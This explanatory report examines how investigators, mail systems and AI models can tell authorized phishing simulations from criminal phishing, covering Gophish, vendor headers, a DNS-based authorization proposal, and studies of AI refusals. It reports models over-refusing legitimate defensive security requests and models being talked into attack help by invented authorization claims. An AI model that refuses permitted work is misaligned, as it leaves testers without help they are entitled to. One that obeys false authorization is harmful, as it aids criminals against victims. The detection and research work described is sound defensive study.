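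Gophish gives every recipient an ID and includes it in the link in their email. When someone follows the link, the server uses the ID to load the right page and record who clicked. According to Gophish's *Landing Pages*, the operator can also record what people type into the page. A separate checkbox turns on recording of passwords, which Gophish stores in plain text.

The results can also show that somebody is investigating the email. *Go Phishing (and Reporting)* (2019), by the security consultancy SpecterOps, explains that a second click from one of Google's IP addresses may mean someone is checking the link with VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files and links. A tester can use this to avoid blaming an employee for the extra click, and a criminal could take it as a warning.

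Some Gophish features are useful only to testers. The software can count the people who reported the email, which Gophish's *Email Reporting* argues matters at least as much as counting clicks. Gophish's *FAQ* also recommends that testers who want to measure how people react have the mail filter temporarily allow the Gophish server. A criminal can use the software without counting reports or following this advice.

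### Default identifying features

In June 2018, Wright added several features that make Gophish easier to recognize. They include two email headers, according to Gophish's *Commit Graph*, a history of changes to the code. X-Mailer conventionally names the software that sent an email, and X-Gophish-Contact is for the operator's contact address. Wright also added a field to a settings file "to support transparency efforts", and the operator enters the address there.

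According to the Gophish code documentation, a recipient can also add a plus sign to the ID in their link, and the server will return its name, the contact address and the date it sent the email. In 2019 the developers added another header, which identifies the server in its web responses.

These features could help a worried recipient find an honest tester quickly. But the operator chooses the contact address, and a criminal could enter a false one. Operators can also change the code, and CyberCX notes that honest testers, too, worry about defenders recognizing their servers. If a company's mail filter blocked everything with "Gophish" in the header, a red team would learn little about how the company handles a realistic attack. A missing contact header is therefore weak evidence that the sender is a criminal. Other vendors' headers have similar weaknesses.

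The control panel can also reveal that a server is running Gophish. By default, the panel uses port 3333, one of the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. If the operator leaves the panel open to the internet, anyone who visits that port can see the Gophish login page. Researchers identified Gophish on that port in both cases below.

### The malware campaign that Talos found

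In October 2024 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, reported that an unknown attacker was using Gophish to infect the computers of Russian-speaking users. The attacker's emails linked to files at disk-yanbex.ru, apparently an imitation of the Russian company Yandex's file-storage service. The server behind that domain was also running Gophish, and the headers of a sample email showed that the email came from that server. This is good evidence that whoever ran Gophish was also distributing the malware.

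Some links led to a Word document. If the victim opened it and enabled its content, the document installed a program that Talos named PowerRAT, which sent details of the computer to the attacker and could run commands the attacker sent back. Other links led to a web page that downloaded a fake copy of the app for VK, a social network popular with Russian speakers. Running the fake app installed DCRAT, which can steal passwords, files and financial information, take screenshots and record what the victim types. In one version, a helper program set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the computer's entire C drive.

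The malware points to an attack, because a tester would have little reason to use a program that steals financial information or to leave a client's whole drive without antivirus protection. Talos also found that the attacker's methods overlapped with those in an attack other researchers had reported that April. The Russian text and VK branding don't help to identify an attack, since they would also suit a test at a Russian company.

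### The Polish server

Hunt.io's *GoPhish Framework Leveraged to Target Polish Government Regulator and Energy Sector* (2025) describes a case with much less evidence. Hunt.io, a company that tracks malicious servers, searched its malware data for hostnames containing "gov" and noticed uregov.pl among more than 1,000 results. Poland's energy regulator is known as URE, and Polish government sites normally end in gov.pl, so the hostname looked like an imitation of ure.gov.pl.

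The domain led to a server that Microsoft hosted in the Netherlands, with a Gophish login page on port 3333. Hunt.io connected 18 more hostnames to the server. Eight imitated Nomad Electric, a Polish solar company. One of these misspelled the company's name and replaced the "i" with "í". Another hostname resembled the name of R.Power, also a solar company. In early March 2025 someone registered mercedes-portal.pl and added a version of it that mentioned Microsoft 365. Other hostnames resembled the names of a gym, a caterer and what seemed to be a law firm.

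Hunt.io concluded that the operator was preparing to collect passwords, especially in the energy sector. But it saw no phishing email or working landing page, and it reported no victims. It also did not report asking any of the imitated organizations whether they had ordered a test. A consultancy running phishing tests for several clients could have left much the same traces.

| What Hunt.io found | If an attacker ran the server | If a consultancy ran it | Which it favors |
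|---|---|---|---|
| A lookalike of the energy regulator's domain | The attacker could pose as the regulator to energy companies | The regulator was a client, or the testers used its name in a lure | Attack, slightly |
| Lookalikes of a gym, a caterer and a law firm | The attacker was also after easy targets | These were other clients | Consultancy, slightly |
| Names from several industries, added over about a year | The attacker kept changing targets | The testers moved from one client to the next | Consultancy, slightly |
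| Eight names imitating Nomad Electric | The attacker was determined to get into one company | One client ordered a thorough test | Neither |
| Gophish, with its control panel open to the internet | The attacker was careless | The testers were careless | Neither |
| Security certificates replaced after a few days | The attacker was switching between campaigns | The testers were switching between campaigns | Neither |
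| A "404" error at every address | The attacker had finished, not started, or hidden the pages | The testers had finished, not started, or hidden the pages | Neither |

The domain imitating the regulator is slight evidence of an attack. A careful consultancy would hesitate to imitate a government body without its agreement, but some testers do imitate government bodies, as the US Army did with the Thrift Savings Plan.

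The gym and the caterer are harder to interpret. They look a bit like a consultancy's clients, since an attacker interested in the power industry would seem to have little use for a gym's passwords. However, the operator may have wanted their names for lures. A tester or an attacker could fool an energy company's staff with an email offering a free gym pass or cheap lunches. Two of the Nomad Electric names begin with "bhp", the usual Polish abbreviation for workplace health and safety, which suggests a fake notice about safety training. Such a notice would work equally well in a test or an attack.

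Gophish shows a generic 404 page to anyone who visits without a recipient's ID, even during a campaign. Hunt.io read too much into the 404 errors when it said they suggested that any phishing pages had been taken down or disabled. Its researchers had no email and therefore no ID, so they probably couldn't have seen a landing page even if one was live. They also couldn't have used the plus-sign feature to find a contact address.

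The 404 page doesn't reliably identify Gophish. When CyberCX searched a scan of the whole IPv4 internet for responses that matched the page, the first filter returned just under 100,000 addresses. The login page on port 3333 was much better evidence that a server was running Gophish.

One operator was likely responsible for everything, given the shared interest in Polish solar companies. This isn't certain, because the R.Power name comes from a certificate issued in February 2024, about a year before most of the other activity, and cloud companies can give an old customer's address to a new one.

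Nomad Electric could have resolved much of the uncertainty by saying whether it had ordered a test. Such a test would explain the names that imitated Nomad Electric, though not necessarily the others. A denial from Mercedes-Benz would be less informative, because testers often imitate brands without telling their owners. Microsoft should also know who was paying for the server. No later report appears to have identified the operator.

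### How much the tool's name is worth

Finding Gophish behind a lookalike domain is good evidence that someone is running or preparing a phishing campaign, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the campaign is a simulation.

The use of Gophish could even be evidence for a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers use Gophish for 20% of the simulated emails a company receives, and criminals use it for 5% of the attacks. The likelihood ratio is 4. If the odds of a simulation were 2 to 3 before anyone identified the software, they would rise to 8 to 3 afterwards. With the percentages reversed, they would fall to 1 to 6. An investigator who doesn't know roughly how often each group uses Gophish can't tell which way to adjust the odds.

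The same applies to tools with stricter labels. SpecterOps marks its phishing platform, Phishmonger, "For Authorized Use Only", but a copy used without authorization would carry the same warning.

### Malware

How the operator uses Gophish is usually better evidence than the fact that they used it. An awareness campaign doesn't need to install a program that controls someone's computer, so malware is strong evidence against an ordinary training exercise.

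Malware does less to rule out a red team, which may install remote-access software to see how far an intruder could get and may try to avoid antivirus software. Some tests also imitate particular kinds of malware. A listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace offers a modified version of Gophish for uses that include simulating ransomware and leaving infected-looking USB drives for people to find.

An investigator therefore has to look at what the program does. A red team's program should stay within the systems the client agreed to and avoid needless damage. A program that collects bank details from home computers, or actually encrypts files and demands payment, is very hard to explain as a test.

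### Real passwords

Many training products avoid keeping passwords. KnowBe4's *Phishing for Sensitive Information Landing Pages* says the company's fake login pages record that someone submitted the form but filter out what they typed. A criminal who wants to get into accounts has to keep the passwords, so a page that discards them is probably part of a simulation.

A phishing page that keeps passwords could belong to a tester or an attacker. Gophish's *Creating the Landing Page*, a tutorial for new users, has the reader turn on password capture. The documentation for SpecterOps' Phishmonger includes a sample log with a readable username and password. Red teams may need real passwords to continue a test, and some beginners may collect them only because they followed the tutorial.

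Gophish's documentation also suggests that red teams avoid suspicion by sending people to the real website after they enter their details, so the lack of a training page doesn't indicate that the sender is a criminal.

An outsider can't see what a server has stored, but can sometimes check whether the page sends the password at all. According to the Gophish FAQ, if the operator leaves password capture off, Gophish removes the password field's name, which a browser needs to submit the password with the form. Anyone who opens the full link can see in the page's code that the name is missing. This is harder to fake than a disclaimer, because a criminal who removed the name would normally lose the password too. The investigator also has to check that no script on the page collects the password another way, and that the page doesn't try to install anything.

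A scope document may require the testers to delete any passwords they capture. But only someone with access to the testers' records, such as the client, can check that they did, so the requirement doesn't help an outsider looking at a live page.

### Targets outside one organization

An employer can permit a test of its own staff, but not of the general public. If the same lure reaches personal email accounts, or people at companies that don't know about the test, it is probably an attack. A large email provider is in a good position to notice this because it can see many organizations' mail.

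The recipients matter more than the domains. The Polish server had lookalike domains for many organizations, but Hunt.io didn't know who, if anyone, had received emails from it. A consultancy can use one server for ten clients, and a vendor can send one template to the staff of thousands of customers, all with permission. The provider would need to find out whether each recipient's employer had agreed.

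Red teams sometimes email people outside the client, such as a supplier's staff, with or without the permission they need. Mistakes in a target list can also send a simulation to a few strangers, so one outside recipient is much weaker evidence of an attack than hundreds are.

### A contact who can confirm the test

An investigator can start with a contact address in a Gophish header, but a criminal could answer messages sent to it and claim to be a tester. The contact is useful if the investigator can check that the person speaks for the employer.

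Employers can provide a better contact. GitLab's *Phishing Program* explains that the software company's security governance team coordinates with its incident response team before a simulation. Employees who report the email therefore reach people who know about the test and can tell them what to do next. A criminal can't arrange this without compromising GitLab or persuading its staff to help.

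Some vendors identify the exercise on the landing page. Barracuda's *Landing Pages* says the security company puts a legal disclaimer on every landing page and doesn't let customers remove it. Customers therefore can't forget the notice, though a criminal can still copy it. Barracuda also disables the pages when a campaign ends, so someone who investigates late may find nothing.

In a red-team test, the defenders usually can't confirm that the phishing is a test, but someone at the client should be able to. If a hosting company is about to shut down the server, the testers can put it in touch with that person without telling the rest of the security team. The hosting company should find the client's phone number independently, and it can reasonably suspend the server if nobody there will confirm the test.

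## Email headers and DNS records that identify a simulation

A hosting company can phone an employer to ask about a test, but a mail filter handles thousands of messages automatically. To recognize a simulation, it needs evidence that software can read, either in the email's headers or in DNS records.

The software that sends an email writes many of its headers and can add new ones. DNS, the domain name system, is the public directory that computers use to find the server behind a domain. A domain's owner can also publish short text entries there, called TXT records. Anyone can read a TXT record, but only someone who controls the domain's DNS settings can add or change one.

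Mail servers use DNS to detect forged senders. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, explains that a server receiving an email checks it against three of the sending domain's DNS records. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for the domain, DKIM provides a key for checking the message's digital signature, and DMARC sets out what to do with mail that fails. These checks help show which domain sent an email, but not whether the domain's owner is a tester or a criminal.

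### The labels that vendors add

KnowBe4 labels its simulated phishing emails with an X-PHISHTEST header. ThreatSim, a simulation product that Proofpoint acquired along with Wombat, adds two headers containing an ID specific to the recipient and campaign. *phishing-training-sigs* (postmodern, 2022), a crowdsourced list, gives different headers for KnowBe4, Proofpoint, Cofense and the InfoSec Institute, so a filter or analyst needs each vendor's label.

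The labels help vendors run their service. ThreatSim's headers, for example, help with tracking messages and fixing problems, according to Ortiz's *Searchable Header in Mail Server*. Labels can also save the security team work. When an employee reports a simulated phishing email with KnowBe4's Phish Alert Button, the software recognizes it, tells the employee, deletes the message and doesn't forward it to the incident team, according to KnowBe4's *"But, But, But... I Didn't Click!" False Positives In Phishing Tests*. Check Point's *Security Awareness Training Email Headers* describes a header with separate values for simulated phishing, training invitations and the feedback people get after responding to a test.

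A notice in the body of the email would serve the same purposes but spoil the test. Few recipients look at the headers, and Ortiz argues that those who do are probably harder to fool. This argument is reasonable for an awareness campaign, but it doesn't work for a red-team test, because the security analysts who read headers are among the people being tested.

Anyone can copy a fixed label in an email's headers. In 2017 a reader sent the Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of online threats, an email whose headers described it as a phishing awareness test and named the company running it. Stevens (2017), in *The Good Phishing Email*, found that the same company had registered the domain in the email's link and that it did sell security training. He didn't open the link, because the vendor might have recorded the reader as having fallen for it. The reader later confirmed that the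 email was a test.

The domain's registration was better evidence than the header because it came from outside the email. But the registration relied on details the buyer supplied, and many buyers now hide theirs, as KnowBe4 did with help-aetna.com.

A vendor's name in the email is also weak evidence of a simulation. Mimecast's *Phishing of Awareness Training Brands* describes criminals who posed as KnowBe4 and as Phish Insight, a simulation service from the security company Trend Micro. They told people to complete their security training and tried to steal their passwords.

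### How mail systems let simulations through

In *Whitelisting On Known Headers Not Recommended* (2021), KnowBe4's founder, Stu Sjouwerman, advises employers not to rely on a known header alone when exempting a simulation from the email filter. He says customers who still want to use a header should replace the default with one of their own.

Microsoft's customers used to let simulations in with mail flow rules, which administrators write to handle certain messages. In 2021 Microsoft told them to switch to a new system, because Microsoft's filters would soon ignore those rules for any email they classified as phishing with high confidence. The filters also ignore customers' lists of allowed senders for such email. Microsoft's *Secure by default* says these lists were too broad and did more harm than good, but it makes an exception for phishing simulations.

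In the new system, the advanced delivery policy, the employer's administrator enters at least one domain and at least one IP address that the vendor sends from, according to Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations*. An email has to match both. If it does, the phishing filters take no action and the links keep working, but the malware filter stays on. The security team gets no alert when an employee reports the email with Outlook's built-in button. An administrator who submits it to Microsoft for analysis gets an automatic reply saying that it is part of a simulation.

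The employer's mail system can use the administrator's list to verify a simulation, because the sender can't edit that list. Under KnowBe4's instructions for the policy, customers enter KnowBe4's sending domains and IP addresses and turn on its DKIM signature. The instructions don't involve the X-PHISHTEST header.

Some simulations don't go through the filter. A customer's administrator can authorize KnowBe4 to place tests directly in employees' inboxes, using a feature called Direct Message Injection. In October 2025, Mimecast's *Service Update* announced the same feature for Microsoft and Google mail.

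Both methods store the employer's permission in its own mail system, where outsiders can't see it. A bank that receives a strange email from a worried customer, for example, can't look up the administrator's list. If an employee forwards one of Microsoft's own simulated emails, Microsoft's filters treat the forwarded copy as normal mail and may open its links to inspect them, which the simulation records as clicks by the employee.

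### García's proposal

Víctor García's *Proposal for the Introduction of Email Headers for Phishing Detection Training* (April 2024) suggested publishing the permission in DNS, where any mail system could check it. The proposal was an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for email. García wanted to stop filters from blocking training emails and to keep reports of those emails from causing false alarms.

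Each simulated email would carry up to four headers.

| Header | Value in García's example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-Simulation | fcbdc611-3807-4cfc-a521-f7beb4ca39ff | Identifies the training session |
| Phishing-Simulation-Provider | example.com | Gives the training provider's domain |
| Phishing-Simulation-Auth | 2654896524568 | Helps the mail system find the recipient organization's DNS record |
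| Phishing-Simulation-Report (optional) | reports@example.com | Gives an address or link for reports of the email |

The organization being tested publishes a TXT record on its own domain. The record lists the domains that may send simulations and the domains that the emails may link to. The record's name includes the value in the Auth header, which differs for each organization so that outsiders can't easily find out who runs simulations.

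The training provider publishes a similar record that lists its own sending and link domains. The recipient organization's record can refer to the provider's record instead of repeating those domains. The provider can then add or remove a domain without asking every customer to change its DNS records.

### From message to verdict

In García's example, a provider at example.com tests a client at example.net. The provider sends the email from test.com and links to example.org.

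The email comes from fake@mail.test.com, has the subject "Message from CEO", and asks user@example.net to send a million dollars to an account. The link leads to transfers.example.org. The client's mail system would handle it as follows:

1. It finds the simulation headers and reads the Auth value, 2654896524568.
2. It looks up 2654896524568.\_pdt.example.net in the client's DNS. The record there permits the senders and links listed in the provider's record.
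3. It looks up the provider's record at \_pdt.example.com, which lists test.com for sending and example.org for links.
4. It compares the sender's domain, mail.test.com, with test.com.
5. It compares the link's domain, transfers.example.org, with example.org.
6. Both match, so it delivers the email.

If any check failed, the mail system would mark the email as suspicious. The example passes only if permission for test.com also covers its subdomains, such as mail.test.com. The draft doesn't include this rule, so two mail systems could handle the same email differently.

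The employee would still see only a request from the chief executive. If the employee reported it, the mail system could send the report and the original headers to reports@example.com.

García also wanted companies that send bulk email for others, such as SendGrid and Mailgun, to run the check before sending. They could then refuse to send an email labelled as a simulation if the recipient's organization hadn't permitted it.

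### Why the recipient's record is better evidence

The sender writes all four headers, so by themselves they are no more reliable than X-PHISHTEST. The provider's record doesn't prove much either, because anyone who owns a domain can publish one. The record on example.net is the real evidence, because an outsider can't create it without access to the client's DNS settings or help from someone who has that access.

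Failing the check is also evidence that an email with García's headers is an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 400 simulations and 100 attacks. All the simulations carry the headers, but 2% fail the check because somebody mistyped a record. Ten of the attacks carry copied headers, and all ten fail. Eight simulations and ten attacks therefore fail the check, which lowers the odds of a simulation from 4:1 to 4:5. García's rule of marking these emails as suspicious is therefore sensible, although it would sometimes flag an honest tester's email.

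Trend Micro used a similar check for Phish Insight. In 2024, the company gave each account a unique 40-character key, which customers had to put in a TXT record on every recipient's domain before a test could go ahead. Trend Micro said this helped prevent abuse of the service. In October 2025, the company discontinued an app that included phishing simulations, so the check may no longer be in use.

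A rule like Trend Micro's would stop the imaginary pump manufacturer from testing its supplier's staff unless someone at the supplier added a record. But as in Iowa, the person who gives permission may lack the authority to do so. For example, a DNS administrator could add a record for a campaign that senior managers had never seen. The record shows that someone at the organization cooperated, which is useful evidence but doesn't replace a scope document.

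One sentence in García's draft requires links to appear in the DNS record of the sender's domain, although in the rest of the draft the recipient's organization gives permission. Software that followed this sentence would let senders approve their own links, which would undo the main advantage of his system.

### What the records leave out

García's records cover domains but not individual campaigns. They have no start or end dates, and the mail system doesn't compare the session's identifier with anything the client has published. Later emails from the same domains would still pass unless the client removed its record after a test. A client that referred to the provider's record would also accept any domains the provider added later.

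The sender check also needs reliable evidence of where the email came from. García doesn't mention SPF or DKIM, which mail systems already use to check this. The simplest fix would be to trust an email's simulation record only if the email passes these existing checks.

Some realistic lures would fail the link check. A copied Microsoft notice might link to Microsoft's real privacy policy, but García's draft requires every link in the body to be on the approved list. The tester would have to remove that link or get permission for Microsoft's domain. The draft doesn't mention attachments or malware, but a final version should have kept malware filters running, as Microsoft's policy does.

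The check doesn't involve the imitated brand, so a simulation that copied a bank's logo could pass without the bank's knowledge or consent. Still, DNS is public, so a bank that received the email with its full headers could look up the client's record. This lookup would have been a better way for Aetna's security analyst to identify KnowBe4's test than working from the headers alone. But customers often send only a screenshot or describe the email over the phone, in which case the bank would have no Auth value to look up.

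A Gmail user can't add a record to Google's domain, and García says his proposal doesn't cover personal mailboxes. He suggests that email providers could let each user approve a training provider. This could work for volunteers, like those at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but an employer couldn't approve one for someone's personal account.

The records could also reveal that an organization runs phishing tests. Giving each organization's record a different name makes it hard to guess, but the name appears in the headers of every test email. An employee who looked there could identify the provider and use its list of domains to recognize later tests. This is a minor drawback for an awareness campaign, and the public list would help anyone trying to find out who owns a lookalike domain. Red teams would have good reason not to use the system, so a missing record would be only weak evidence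 of an attack.

García published only one version of the draft, which expired on 4 October 2024. It seems to have no successor, and there is no sign that the IETF, a simulation vendor or a mail company adopted it. By contrast, an IETF working group spent years on the latest revision of DMARC. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the new version moved onto the Standards Track, the IETF's route for formal internet standards, in May 2026.

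Too few people may have had a reason to support the proposal. Vendors, their customers and mail systems would all have had to change, and many of them already had a way to deliver simulations. Brand owners and outside investigators had more to gain from a public record, but they don't buy simulations and have little influence over how vendors send them.

Even if everyone had adopted the system, it would work only after someone sent the email. A person or AI model asked to write the lure has no email headers to check, so evidence has to come from the request itself or from verifying the requester's identity.

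## A stated authorization in a request to an AI model

An AI model asked to write a lure usually has only the request and anything the person said earlier in the conversation. The person can say their employer approved the work, but the model can't phone the employer to check.

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) played a malicious user claiming to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test a Wikipedia login page for weaknesses. Claude Code declined because it couldn't verify the person's job or Wikipedia's permission. Jones and colleagues think this was right, but add that security professionals would have little use for a model that turned down all such work.

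### What a wrong answer costs

The harm from helping a criminal depends partly on how well models write phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), 54% of recipients clicked on personalized emails that an AI system had produced without human help. Emails by human experts did equally well, compared with 12% for a control group. The experiment had only 101 participants. When Reuters helped test chatbot-written emails on 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked, according to Carrier Management (2025).

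*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its approved phishing training. Generic emails fooled 3.7% of recipients when a model wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. Models also searched the web for information about individual staff and wrote them personalized emails, which cost about $0.03 each and fooled 10.0%. The 100 personalized emails that a security researcher wrote by hand fooled 24.2%.

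The gap between 3.7% and 10.0% probably overstates the effect of personalization. Only people with information about them online could get a personalized email, while most generic emails went to people without any. Among staff with public information, click rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group.

A single generic lure gives a criminal little more than an old template would, but hundreds of personalized lures help much more because the model also replaces hours of research. A model therefore has more reason to be careful when a request includes a list of names and facts about each person.

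A refusal may not stop a determined criminal, though. Czybik and colleagues used freely available models on their own hardware, and a criminal could do the same. But in a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than those models did, so commercial models may still offer criminals some advantage.

An honest tester who wants a routine lure can find many in vendors' catalogues, so a refusal does little harm. It does more harm to a small employer that can't afford a vendor, or to a security team that wants to imitate an attack it suffered last week.

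### Refusals at a student competition

In March 2026, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI models and tests them, reported in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that stating an authorization can backfire. They studied 2,390 prompts from students doing legitimate defensive work in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers.

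The study covered three models from 2024, which refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused more often when a prompt contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and also when it contained a sign of authorization, such as "blue team" (the usual name for defenders) or "authorized".

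| Feature of the prompt | Refusal rate with it | Refusal rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Sign of authorization | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Sign of authorization, among prompts with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |
| Sign of authorization, before and after rewriting the same prompts to remove it | 21.8% | 13.7% |

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A statement of authorization may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick it.

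### Problems with the comparison

The study provides little direct evidence about phishing, because its eight task categories include analyzing malware and configuring firewalls but not writing deceptive emails. A model might treat a request to deceive someone quite differently from a request to secure a server.

The researchers also identified authorization by searching for keywords, some of which don't express it, such as "our network", "competition" and "defender". Defender is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus software, so a student asking how to configure it could have ended up in the authorized group without claiming permission for anything.

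Another keyword search identified the refusals. It counted any reply containing phrases such as "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a check of 200 replies, the search classified 50% as refusals, while human judges classified 35% that way, so the true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones. The errors could also have affected the comparison if prompts that mentioned "our network" tended to get answers about potentially malicious traffic.

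The 50.0% refusal rate is especially uncertain. The published percentages imply that only about ten prompts contained both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorization, and that the models refused five of them. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Students may also have mentioned their authorization more often when asking for something that sounded dangerous. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it kept the prompts' technical content the same. A model removed the signs of authorization, and the refusal rate fell by 8.1 percentage points. However, judging from the rates, only about 130 prompts had such signs, so the fall amounts to roughly ten refusals.

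Some of those ten might have disappeared anyway, because a model that refuses a request once may accept it on a second try. Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the refused prompts but don't report retrying the original wording, which would have shown how often this happened. The rewriting may also have softened the prompts in other ways.

These results are modest evidence that claiming authorization didn't help honest users of 2024 models and may have hurt them a little. They don't show that the models were wrong to distrust the claim, because none of the competition prompts came from criminals. If criminals claim authorization more often than honest testers do, the claim is evidence against the person making it. Criminals do make the claim. The attackers in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 falsely presented their work as defensive testing.

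### Tests on newer models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in November 2026, using software vulnerabilities instead of phishing. The researchers asked models to find a flaw in a program, demonstrate it, or turn it into a working attack. Security experts rated how close each demonstration came to an attack. This let the researchers count refusals of fairly safe requests separately from those of risky ones.

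On 50 of the tasks, they added four explanations to the request. In one, the user claimed to be carrying out a penetration test covered by "our agreed scope and written authorization". In the others, the user claimed to be a student, an in-house security engineer or someone running a benchmark.

Three of the five models tested this way hardly changed their behavior. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful, accepting 53.4% of the safe requests without an explanation and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. It refused every risky request either way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% without an explanation to between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. The student's explanation had the largest effect on both models, although it didn't mention a client's permission.

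Each model attempted each task only once, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Still, the same explanations seem to have made one model less useful to honest people and another more useful to criminals. A tester can't assume that either stating an authorization or leaving it out will help.

A refusal may come from a company's separate safety filter rather than from the AI model itself. Across all 430 tasks, these filters accounted for 99.5% of the refusals from commercial models. If a filter stops a request because of its subject, a detailed explanation may make no difference.

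In other studies, models almost never refused. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models attacked a test system after being told that the work was authorized, and none of them persistently refused. An earlier draft counted capacity failures in Anthropic's service as refusals and reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Bissyande (2026) asked 40 coding agents to copy a website and gave them an invented harmless reason. None refused, though many failed to produce a working copy.

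Neither study made the same requests without the explanation, so it isn't clear that the explanation made the difference. The second study is closer to phishing, but people copy web pages for many legitimate reasons. No published test appears to have compared how current models respond to requests for phishing emails with and without a stated authorization.

Jones and colleagues propose that AI agents should rely less on what users claim and more on what the agents can observe. They found that some models refused to attack a harmless dummy page because it appeared at a real organization's web address. An agent that examined the page first might have detected that it was a dummy.

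They also propose that agents always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, power and transportation. That may be reasonable for break-ins, where a mistake could shut down a hospital. A similar rule for phishing would deny help to the NHS and UC San Diego Health, which have good reason to test their staff.

### One request in four versions

Suppose someone wants a model to write an email saying that an invoice is waiting on Microsoft OneDrive and that the reader must sign in to see it. The person might ask for this email in four ways. The pump manufacturer is the invented company whose phishing scope appeared earlier.

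| Version | What the person adds | How easy it is to invent | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | Nothing | There is nothing to invent | Ask who will receive it, or offer a teaching example |
| Stated role | "I run phishing tests for a pump manufacturer" | Takes one sentence | Much the same |
| Detailed scope | The managing director's approval, 600 staff, dates, a contact, a form that discards passwords, and a request for a training page | Takes a few minutes | Write the training page and an email that suits it |
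| Outside targets | The same scope, plus 50 accounts staff at companies that buy the pumps | Adding them weakens the person's case | Help with the company's own staff only |

A request for a phishing email with no context could come from a tester, a criminal, a teacher preparing a lesson or a novelist. Asking who will receive the email is sensible. The person can lie, but some people will unknowingly reveal a problem, such as wanting to get into a former partner's account.

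Anyone can state a role in a request, and an attacker is about as likely as an authorized tester to state the same one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The stated role helps the model infer what kind of help the person wants, but it is very weak evidence that they have permission. It would become weaker still if models wrote better lures for people who stated it, because more attackers would then do so.

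Most of the detailed scope is easy to fake, though it looks much more convincing. The managing director's name may be on the company's website, and anyone can make up dates and an approval. A criminal could also ask another AI model to write the scope. A real scope might be less tidy than a fake one, as the Iowa contract was, so a model shouldn't give much weight to polish.

An agent with web access could check a few details, such as whether the contact's phone number appears on the manufacturer's website. A match would show that the number is genuine, but a criminal could have copied it. The agent would still need someone at the company to confirm the test.

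The detail is more useful for deciding what to write. If the person says the form will discard passwords, an agent building the landing page can make the form do that. If the person asks for a training page, the model can write an email whose warning signs the page will explain. This gives an honest tester what they asked for, but a criminal would have to rework the email and page before using them to steal anything.

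A model can also compare the request with the scope, if the person has pasted it in. The manufacturer's scope didn't include permission to use Microsoft's name, so the model should point out that the OneDrive email falls outside it. An honest tester may be glad to catch the mistake before the email goes out.

The model has a reason to decline to include the customers' staff even if everything in the stated scope is true, because the manufacturer can't consent on behalf of other companies' employees. The model should explain this and can still help test the manufacturer's own staff. The person may have made an honest mistake, such as copying addresses from the wrong list.

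This is the clearest of the four versions, but it won't catch many criminals. A careful criminal would leave the customers out of the request and email them anyway, since the model can't control where the email goes. Email addresses can also make a legitimate request look suspicious, because a company's staff may use several domains after a merger.

### Partial help

A model that is unsure about the request can help without writing a perfect lure. It can write an email with visible warning signs, use an invented brand, or write the training page.

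An email with warning signs suits an awareness campaign because the training page can point out what the reader missed. It is less useful for measuring how staff would cope with a skilled attacker, since people fall less often for emails that are easy to spot.

The type of warning sign also matters, because a criminal can correct a spelling mistake in seconds, but a story that doesn't fit the reader's job takes more work to fix. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 US workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the emails mentioned only the workplace, and 43.0% of the time when the emails also used the person's name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project.

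But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. One participant noticed that an email mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of their job. Others said a real message like that would have come by phone or on Microsoft Teams. The participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the percentages may not match behavior at work. Even so, the study suggests that a model can make a lure less dangerous by leaving out personal details and using a story that a careful reader would question.

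A fictional brand avoids using Microsoft's name without its consent and keeps worried recipients from calling Microsoft about the email. An invented file-sharing service can still teach people to check who sent a link and why they need to sign in. But staff may be suspicious only because they don't recognize the service, which would make the test easier to spot than a real attack. A criminal could also quickly replace the invented name with a real one, so this change does more to protect brand owners from honest testers than to stop criminals.

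The training page is the safest of the three to write, because a criminal would have little use for a page that tells victims they have just fallen for a phishing email. The model could just as safely write instructions for reporting suspicious emails or a note preparing the help desk for questions. The training page's benefits may be small, judging by the San Diego trial, but CREST found that simulations with brief training didn't harm people's wellbeing.

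This kind of help would be enough for most awareness campaigns, but not for a red team, which needs a convincing lure without obvious flaws and doesn't need a training page until the test is over. A red team that needs only a few lures can write them itself. The researcher in the German experiment spent about seven minutes on each personalized email, including looking up the recipient, and fooled a larger share of recipients than the models did. A red team that wants a model to do this work at scale needs better evidence than its own description of the job, such as an identity check by the company that runs the model.

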